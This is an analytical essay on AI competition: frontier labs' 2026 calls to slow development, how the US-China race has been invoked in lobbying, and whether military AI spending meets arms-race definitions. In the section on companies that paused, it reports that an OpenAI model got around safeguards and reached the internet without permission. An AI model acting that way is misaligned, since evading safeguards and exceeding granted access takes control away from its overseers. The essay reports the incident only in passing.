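On the day Amodei's essay appeared, his rival Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also lists Nadella as a supporter, though he wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster. It names the investor David Sacks among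 those who questioned Amodei's motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, so the steps that required government action lacked government support.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agreed with Amodei about the danger but not about who should deal with it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes an "outright race" for market share and investors' money. He points out that Anthropic was winning it and opposes letting the industry regulate itself. A company in first place has the most to gain from an agreement that slows everyone equally. This does not show that Amodei was insincere, but it makes his support for joint limits weaker evidence of sincerity than a decision to slow down alone would be.

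### Companies that stopped

OpenAI had already paused training twice. In the summer it stopped training its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, a pause that Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the second pause came at a "real competitive cost".

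Anthropic followed on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company had put off until at least January its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this wait could grow longer.

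UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which will make up some of the time lost to the delay. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software engineer in Tech Trenches, gives Anthropic little credit for the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay in October, in a filing that warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds were also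 buying them that day.

The filing is better evidence of the delay than the essay is, because a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties. The sceptic accepts that Anthropic moved something. The filing's warning about competitors is weaker evidence that the delay set Anthropic back, because companies list almost every risk they can think of in such documents. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If he is right, that was a larger sacrifice than six weeks of pre-training.

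These pauses show that a laboratory can slow down alone for a few weeks, but not that it could stop for a year. OpenAI paused after its own systems had got out of control, when continuing also carried risks. Anthropic paused while it was ahead, which is when its revised policy allows for a pause. If a laboratory in third place stopped without an incident, that would be much stronger evidence against the view that competition rules out restraint.

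OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Anthropic's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI will publish its own scores, though rivals could learn from them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the two also complained that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This uncertainty is the problem in an assurance game. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want an industry with room for many successful companies and reject "a race in which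 one company should emerge as the sole winner".

### "Race to the top"

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a "race to the bottom" in safety, but says that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic is supposed to show that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

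Some events fit Amodei's account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic's first one in 2023, and Altman matched the promise on evaluators within a day. But the companies can loosen their promises one after another, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field.

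The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that this admission undermines the strategy. Anthropic is pursuing superintelligence and better safety at once, so it pushes its rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei also says that the strategy works to some extent from behind, Anthropic could set an example without leading. He also suspects that some recruits praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

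A better test is whether the companies keep a promise when doing so goes against their interests. The blogger praised the commitment to embedded evaluators as excellent, but he reports that the companies have not given the evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

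## How has the race with China been used in American policy since 2023?

AI companies competing with each other often tell the American government that the race that matters is with China. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate committee that AI could create "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the law professor Gilad Abiri, he still opposed a pause, which he said would hand power to adversaries who did not share American values. Six years earlier Amodei had warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", but by 2023 he saw the same danger as a reason to stay ahead. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, cites the earlier warning against him.

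### The case for winning

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI as soon as 2027, defining it as AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought AGI would take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year later. Superintelligence would then speed up every field of science and technology and give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China got there first, its government might set up a totalitarian world regime that nobody could overthrow. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

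Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to spend trillions of dollars on data centres and power stations. He also wanted much stricter security at the laboratories, because a spy who copied a finished model would wipe out the American lead.

He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI later, so evidence that China is not racing today does not refute him. But his argument fails if any of its steps is wrong. For example, if superintelligence followed AGI by ten years instead of one, rivals would have time to catch up, and a lead of a few months would matter very little.

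Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead would have time to stop and fix a problem, unlike a country two months ahead. The model in "Racing to the Precipice" partly supports him, since doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum. But doubling the enmity between the teams cancels that gain, and a contest for the survival of the free world is extremely hostile.

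Amodei proposed a more conciliatory plan that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and it would offer other countries a share in AI's benefits if they supported democracy. Isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

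Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the letters of 2015 and 2023, reported that the strategy was catching on among people in national security, AI safety and technology. He objected that nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, so the coalition might win the race and then lose control of what it had built. Amodei's plan also requires a government facing lasting inferiority to wait for the offer. The Cairo Review article warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might instead move against Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

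In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that the government itself race to acquire AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program". The commission's one-sentence definition of AGI combined two very different targets, at least matching people across all cognitive domains and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task.

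Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In its 793-page report, the commission mentioned AGI only where it recommended the programme, and it gave no evidence that China had such a programme. Helberg could still have been right, but the original Manhattan Project was partly a response to an exaggerated fear of a rival.

### What counts as winning

Under Joe Biden, senior officials mostly thought of winning the race as being first. According to Axios reporters quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they privately described every move as a way to keep China "from beating us to the AI punch".

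Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with some of the best American ones. *The AI Security Bubble* (2026) notes that American media called the release a "Sputnik moment".

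People drew conflicting lessons from R1. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The Cairo Review article treats R1 as evidence that chip controls had not stopped Chinese developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people had overrated DeepSeek, but he saw R1 as a reason to keep the controls, because DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it could get as many chips as it wanted.

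Three days after taking office, Trump signed his own order, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". On 23 July 2025 his administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with more than 90 actions for federal agencies. They included removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. In his speech launching the plan, Trump said that America had started the AI race and would win it, as quoted in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

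The plan's opening line describes a race for "global dominance in AI", but what would end the race is less clear. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* warns against mistaking the plan for strategic clarity, because factions in the American government were still fighting over each decision. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* asks what the United States is racing towards.

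For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", where the stack is everything from chips and data centres to the models that run on them. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In May, before the plan came out, the University of Technology Sydney (2025) had already described the rivalry as a contest over standards and adoption as well as models.

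Sacks's race has no finish line, because customers can always switch suppliers. A country that leads in sales has not won a lasting advantage, but the word "dominance" makes its market share sound like a decisive strategic one. The race resembles the one that Feigenbaum and McCorduck described in 1983, when the fear was that the world would buy its computers from Japan. It is easier to tell who is ahead than in a race to AGI, because anyone can look at which country's chips and models other countries use.

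### Selling chips or withholding them

These ideas of winning lead to opposite policies on chips. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, the United States should keep advanced chips away from China, as Anthropic has urged. If winning means that the world uses American technology, export controls lose customers for Nvidia and give Chinese companies more reason to make their own chips. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones.

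Each company's idea of winning suits its business. Nvidia makes its money selling chips, whereas Anthropic sells none and competes with Chinese developers. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, calls the race a "double-edged sword" for firms such as Nvidia and Oracle, because the story that helps them win support at home also closes foreign markets to them.

Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that badly explained controls have led other countries to push out American companies in favour of local suppliers, even when those suppliers are not ready. The Cairo Review article puts the cost to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars and adds that China retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals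 and rare earths. None of this shows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited American chips, the comparison Clark's argument depends on. R1 could mean that the controls failed, or that they slowed China down by less than their supporters had hoped.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In May it withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales around the world, and Trump signed chip deals in the Middle East. The administration later allowed Nvidia to ship the more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes this as a sign that the American government has not consistently been racing. However, selling the H200 counts as racing under Sacks's definition.

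### An argument for almost anything

American companies used the race with China to lobby the government years before ChatGPT. Transformer, drawing on the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

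Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In his prepared notes, he called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and added that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. China's progress in AI had little bearing on privacy, the subject of the hearing.

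Other opponents of regulation followed him. According to the AI Now Institute, the race was one of the main arguments against a federal privacy law, a set of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. The institute's *US China AI Race* describes how a sporadic talking point became an institutional position, which companies, the military and government bodies promoted together. Over the years the people who invoked the race wanted very different things:

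| Year | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman, for OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg, for Facebook | Freedom to develop facial recognition, and no break-up of the company |
| 2022 | Opponents of antitrust reform | Defeat of bills aimed at large technology companies |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 |
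| 2025 | OpenAI | Looser copyright limits on training data, and relief from state AI laws |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Strict chip controls, and more energy for data centres |
| 2025 | Nvidia | Fewer limits on selling chips abroad |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The campaign may have influenced him, but the reasons he gave do not show that it did.

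The next year the companies turned to other states' laws. OpenAI replied to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its Action Plan by warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including one on copyright. OpenAI said that state rules could hurt the country's competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most powerful models. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements warning that the United States was in an AI race with China. Its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead.

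In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI arms race to China. Despite this argument, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December Trump signed an executive order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Meanwhile Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had started a campaign fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million and opposed policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI.

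The race also gave companies a reason to work with the military. The chief executives of Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the armed forces, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, arguing that China might win. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the same companies had been lobbying for years, so their influence is hard to separate from officials' own worries.

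In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika justified the change in a blog post by citing a global competition in which "democracies should lead". Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, which gave the danger of an arms race as a reason to keep AI out of weapons.

### "When the Chips Are Down"

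The fullest study of these uses is *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Its evidence includes advertisements, submissions to the government, congressional testimony, essays by company leaders, and reporting on who funds whom and who has worked where. Transformer's article on how Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that the US is in an AI race with China, written by one of the paper's authors, draws largely on the paper.

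The researchers find that different groups used the race under Biden and under Trump. Under Biden, those with influence included Eric Schmidt, the think tanks CSET and RAND, and Anthropic, and the main result was chip controls meant to contain China. Under Trump, influence passed to people connected with Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, and the main results were deregulation and the drive to export American technology. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz; Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had worked at Scale AI; and Helberg, who became an under secretary of state, had advised the head of Palantir.

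Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two of the groups whose influence the article describes, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, is Transformer's editor. Transformer is more believable when it names its funder's grantees among those who spread a misleading story, because it had a reason to leave them out. Readers may want to be more careful with its account of Andreessen Horowitz and the Trump administration, which disagree with the foundation about regulation.

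Shared employers and funders show that people had access to each other and similar opinions, but the officials might have made the same decisions without the companies. Some officials had worried about China for years, and many of these people probably found each other because they already agreed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further elsewhere, arguing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Wire China ran a similar argument that the actual race to AGI is between American companies, which cite the threat of Chinese AGI when they lobby against oversight. Even if American actors are the main promoters of this story, China could still be racing.

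### Would deregulation help?

Abiri asks whether a country that believes it is in an AI arms race should deregulate, without trying to settle whether the competition really is one. He calls deregulating for this reason the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead in AI will last, rules slow companies down a great deal, and developing AI faster without rules makes the country safer.

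He argues that leads do not last, citing Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good argument against seeking a permanent lead in ordinary AI products, but a weaker one against Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few months will be decisive once AI can do AI research. Politicians can also see a small gap as a reason to hurry.

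Abiri's evidence that rules do not slow innovation comes partly from some companies' reports that good governance makes development smoother, and partly from environmental law. One review of research on environmental rules found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness. It is less clear that this applies to AI. A car maker can plan for an emissions standard years ahead, but an AI developer that has to wait for a safety test before each release loses weeks in which rivals may catch up. The delay depends on the rule, and a duty to report serious incidents, for example, would cause none.

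His strongest argument is that a badly protected or untested American model could help criminals break into computers or help terrorists make a biological weapon, whether or not America was ahead. Aschenbrenner believes that a stolen model would wipe out America's lead, so even someone who takes the race completely seriously has a reason to support strict security rules for AI companies.

Some American politicians who invoke the race with China also support regulation. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer called for safeguards while warning that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired a May 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said when announcing it that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At the hearing, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said she wanted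 to win against China too, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

Abiri finds a similar but not identical pattern in China. In July 2023 its regulators dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before offering any generative AI service, but kept security assessments and strict rules on content.

### Self-interest and truth

The people who describe a race with China benefit so much from the story that many critics suspect it is false. Their self-interest is a reason to give their word less weight and to look for independent evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong, because a true story could benefit them just as much. In the late 1950s, American politicians and defence officials claimed that the Soviet Union had far more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and helped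 justify a large military build-up. New intelligence, including satellite photographs, refuted it by showing that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

Nvidia and Anthropic each stand to gain from their position in the chip debate, but that doesn't refute either side. Aschenbrenner's case is similar. Lawfare noted in 2024 that he was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, and the fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have invested because he believed his argument. But the fund mainly buys shares in energy, chips and data centres, which gain if companies keep building, whether or not China is racing. His investments are evidence that he believes in the boom, but much weaker evidence of what he believes about China.

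Some people who do not sell AI also believe in the race. In a June working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He worries that nobody is regulating either race and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Lobbyists who describe the same rivalry usually conclude instead that regulation must wait.

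The lobbying record does undermine arguments that go straight from the race to a particular policy. People have cited the race in arguments about subsidies, copyright law, facial recognition, chip sales and chip bans, so it gives little reason to choose one policy over another. Each demand needs its own argument about how it would help, and companies that cite the race when lobbying often leave that argument out.

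### 2026

The companies' use of the race has become more complicated since some of them began to ask for a slowdown. In August 2026, the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* called Anthropic's position incoherent because limits on AI development would need China's cooperation, while Anthropic also wants to deny China chips and accuses Chinese companies of copying its models. Seeking limits with a rival and denying it technology can be compatible, as they were in American arms control talks with the Soviet Union. But a government that is losing access to chips may be less willing to accept limits that a rival proposes.

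The Internet Governance Project also warned companies that the race argument gives the government a reason to shut out foreigners, and even to review and license American models, because it implies that AI is vital to national security. Companies that have spent years stressing the military importance of AI would find it hard to object.

The Trump administration has so far preferred trying to win the race to slowing down. In the spring of 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The American and Chinese governments were nevertheless considering official talks about AI, with Bessent leading the American side. In September, after a summit with Xi Jinping, the administration announced a dialogue with China on AI. Trump had already rejected calls from Amodei and others to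 slow down, and within days of the announcement he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

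## Does military competition in AI meet the definition of an arms race?

When Trump said the United States would not be putting on the brakes, he assumed there was a race. Political scientists wrote their definitions of an arms race with armed forces in mind, so that assumption can at least be checked for military competition. The best-known check, Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), concluded that there was no AI arms race. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons.

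### A technology, not a weapon

Scharre first objects to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He quotes Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019 that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

He thinks that countries may well be racing to adopt AI, but that the larger gains will probably come from civilian uses. He compares AI adoption to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's grew by 7%. Military power followed economic growth, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

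This is a good argument against calling the whole competition in AI an arms race, but it doesn't rule out an arms race in weapons that use AI. Steam was also a general-purpose technology, used in mills and railways, yet Britain and France raced to put it into warships. James Lewis of CEPA goes further than Scharre and describes AI as a software tool that is "not easily made lethal". That description is less convincing now that Ukrainian companies have begun fitting cheap drones with cameras and small computers that steer them into tanks.

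Scharre's second objection is that military spending on AI is too small for an arms race. He accepts that the United States and China arguably meet most of Wallace's conditions, since their capabilities are roughly comparable and each makes policy with the other in mind. But analysts at Bloomberg Government found only about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget of more than $700 billion, or roughly 0.7%. Private companies spend far more on AI, but Scharre points out that most of that money does not go into weapons.

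### Can AI spending pass the test?

Wallace's threshold is a growth rate for a whole military budget, while Scharre's 0.7% is AI's share of the Pentagon's budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its $5 billion in AI spending in one year and changed nothing else, its budget would have grown from $700 billion to $705 billion, or by 0.7%. For AI alone to push growth to 10%, AI spending would have had to rise by $70 billion, to 15 times the original amount. Even if the rest of the budget had grown by 4.5%, in the middle of Wallace's normal range, AI spending would have had to rise almost ninefold in one year.

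A government could therefore double its military AI spending three years in a row, to $40 billion, and the third doubling would still add less than 3 percentage points to its budget growth. Wallace's test can detect a race in battleships, which were expensive enough to affect total spending, but it would miss almost any race in a cheap technology.

Scharre can reasonably reply that a cheap competition does not do the damage he associates with an arms race, in which rivals spend more and more of their national wealth for little or no advantage. But the signatories of the 2015 letter feared autonomous weapons because the weapons would be cheap, so a test based only on ruinous increases in spending cannot settle whether they were right.

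Applying the 10% threshold to AI spending alone would make the test too easy to meet. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew by 31% a year between 2021 and 2024. Spending on almost any new technology grows that fast when it starts from very little, whether or not a rival is buying it too.

### Why the counts differ

The Pentagon requested about $0.8 billion for AI for 2021, while Bloomberg counted $5 billion for 2020. The figures probably differ because the request covers only programmes that are mainly about AI, whereas Bloomberg's analysts searched the research budget for anything related to it. Money spent on improving a missile's ability to recognise its target, for example, may appear in the budget under missiles. In October 2025 Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Pentagon itself had no good answer to how much it spends on AI.

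The budget request for 2027, which the Pentagon presented in April 2026, is just as hard to read:

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for 2021 | $0.8 billion | AI programmes |
| Bloomberg's count for 2020 | $5 billion | AI-related research and development |
| Request for 2027, procurement budget | $4.2 billion | "Sovereign" AI infrastructure |
| Request for 2027, one-off funds | $46 billion | Government-owned AI infrastructure |
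| Request for 2027 | $53.6 billion | Drones, autonomy and logistics |
| Request for 2027 | About $75 billion | The $53.6 billion plus counter-drone technology, munitions and advanced uncrewed aircraft |

The $4.2 billion comes from Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*, and the $46 billion from MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $4.2 billion may be part of the $46 billion.

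The Pentagon's budget request would give $53.6 billion to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its office for developing drones, up from $225.9 million in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all the department's work on uncrewed systems under one heading, so part of the increase is probably money that used to appear elsewhere. According to *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets*, the money would also pay for training drone operators and defending bases. The total covers drones that soldiers fly by remote control as well as drones that find their own targets.

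### The 2027 budget

Jay Hurst, the Pentagon's comptroller, asked for $1.5 trillion at a press briefing (Pentagon transcript, *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, April 2026). The American Action Forum, a think tank, puts the 2026 total at $1.06 trillion, so the request would be a 42% increase, about four times Wallace's threshold before adjusting for inflation.

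Hurst said that the request would triple spending on drones and counter-drone technology. If he meant the $75 billion, about $50 billion of it is new and accounts for just under 5 of the 42 percentage points. The $46 billion for AI infrastructure, if all of it is new, adds a little over 4 more. Together they come close to Wallace's threshold even if nothing else in the budget grows. AI spending can therefore reach the threshold, or nearly, but only if a government requests more money for drones in one year than Ukraine or South Korea spends on its entire military. Scharre said in 2025 that AI was about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, but he relied on an older Bloomberg count. Drones and AI infrastructure make up nearly 7% of the 2027 request.

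However, Congress has not approved either sum. Both belong to a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported on 12 November that the full request looked unlikely to pass. A week later, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026).

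The Senate's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, MeriTalk reports, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The total is about 0.6% of the bill, though other parts may also pay for AI. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $14 billion for the F-35 fighter. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI could not be the Pentagon's top priority, whatever its leaders said, because the F-35 was. The Senate's bill is consistent with his claim, though the administration's request would have proved him wrong.

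Without the $350 billion, the request is $1.15 trillion, about 9% more than in 2026 before inflation and just under Wallace's threshold. But the 2026 total seems to include roughly $150 billion that Congress approved through reconciliation that year. Excluding that money, the regular budget would grow by more than a quarter, so whether the United States passes the test depends on which money is counted. Wallace also measured what governments spent, whereas these figures show what Congress lets the Pentagon spend, often over several years.

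Wallace also required that the growth come from the rivalry itself. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the bill by citing the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). It also mentions low munitions stocks, which American military operations in 2026 had exposed. Hurst cited repairs to barracks, higher pay and 800,000 new jobs. China is one reason for the increase, but replacing missiles after a war with Iran does not meet Wallace's requirement for an arms race with China.

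The growth must be abnormal on both sides. China announced defence budget increases of 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, faster than Wallace's norm but below his threshold. Foreign analysts think China spends much more than it announces, but this would raise the growth rate only if the unannounced spending were growing faster than the rest. China publishes no figure for military AI. In 2021 CSET estimated from a sample of purchase records that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it, or about 0.9% of the official budget for 2020. On these figures the two countries are not in an arms race by Wallace's definition, and would not be even if Congress passed the whole request.

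### A race on a flat budget

By Huntington's definition, a qualitative arms race can take place on a flat budget. In *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, Freedberg (2026) reports that in June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was prepared to give up some "exquisite" (very advanced and expensive) weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if extra money did not arrive. This would let the Pentagon buy new kinds of weapons without changing its total budget.

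Research and development spending is a better indicator of a qualitative race. GovCIO Media reports that the Pentagon requested $210.4 billion for it in 2027, a 45% increase from $144.9 billion. But much of that is for missile defence and new aircraft, and the money has not yet been spent.

Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University who has worked with Sharkey and Altmann's committee on robot arms control, argues that a race is already under way. In a 2021 article in Nature she called for an end to an "emerging AI cold war", and her 2023 book is called *The AI Military Race*. She focuses mainly on the rules governments should agree on to stop the spread of military AI, and does not rely on a spending threshold. Others use the phrase for nuclear dangers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists arms racing as one of three ways AI makes a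 nuclear war started by humans more likely.

Garcia and Scharre both think that countries are competing to use AI in war, that the competition is dangerous, and that governments should cooperate to reduce the danger. They disagree about whether to call it a race. Scharre rejects the word for a practical reason, as he worries that it encourages states to hurry. He has had little success in discouraging its use. For example, CNAS's *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200* (2025) lists his December 2025 interview with Defense One's podcast under the title "Paul Scharre Explains the Global AI Arms Race".

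Whether Garcia's word fits in Huntington's sense depends on whether each side is choosing its weapons because of the other's. There is good evidence that the United States is. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and soldiers. Replicator was a response to China's forces as a whole, not to Chinese autonomous weapons.

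China's side is harder to judge. Its armed forces have made "intelligentised" warfare part of their official thinking, and they displayed uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Some people in Washington expect China to automate faster because an authoritarian government does not trust its soldiers. Scharre doubts this because the Chinese officers he has talked to are sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it. But he fears that the Chinese military may test its weapons less carefully because it feels behind.

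Each side also has trouble knowing what the other has. Satellites can count ships and aircraft, but they can't show how well a swarm's software works. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats a warning from the engineer Missy Cummings that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so lead others to chase abilities that nobody has.

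Scharre prefers to describe the military competition as a contest of adoption. He told 80,000 Hours that American laboratories may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the American military is five or even ten years behind the laboratories. A lead of a few months at the frontier therefore matters very little compared with how well each military learns to use the technology, as armies once had to learn to use tanks. His account of how slowly armed forces change is persuasive, but Huntington's races also involved learning to use new weapons, so a contest of adoption could be an arms race too, if each side hurried because the other did.

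### An arms race in speed

Scharre does accept that one kind of military competition could resemble an arms race. Two forces might each need ten seconds to detect a threat, decide what to do and fire. If one automates part of the work and needs only five seconds, the other loses most exchanges until it automates too. Both then need five seconds, neither has gained an advantage, and the next round of automation starts from there. Eventually people have too little time to check what the machine has chosen.

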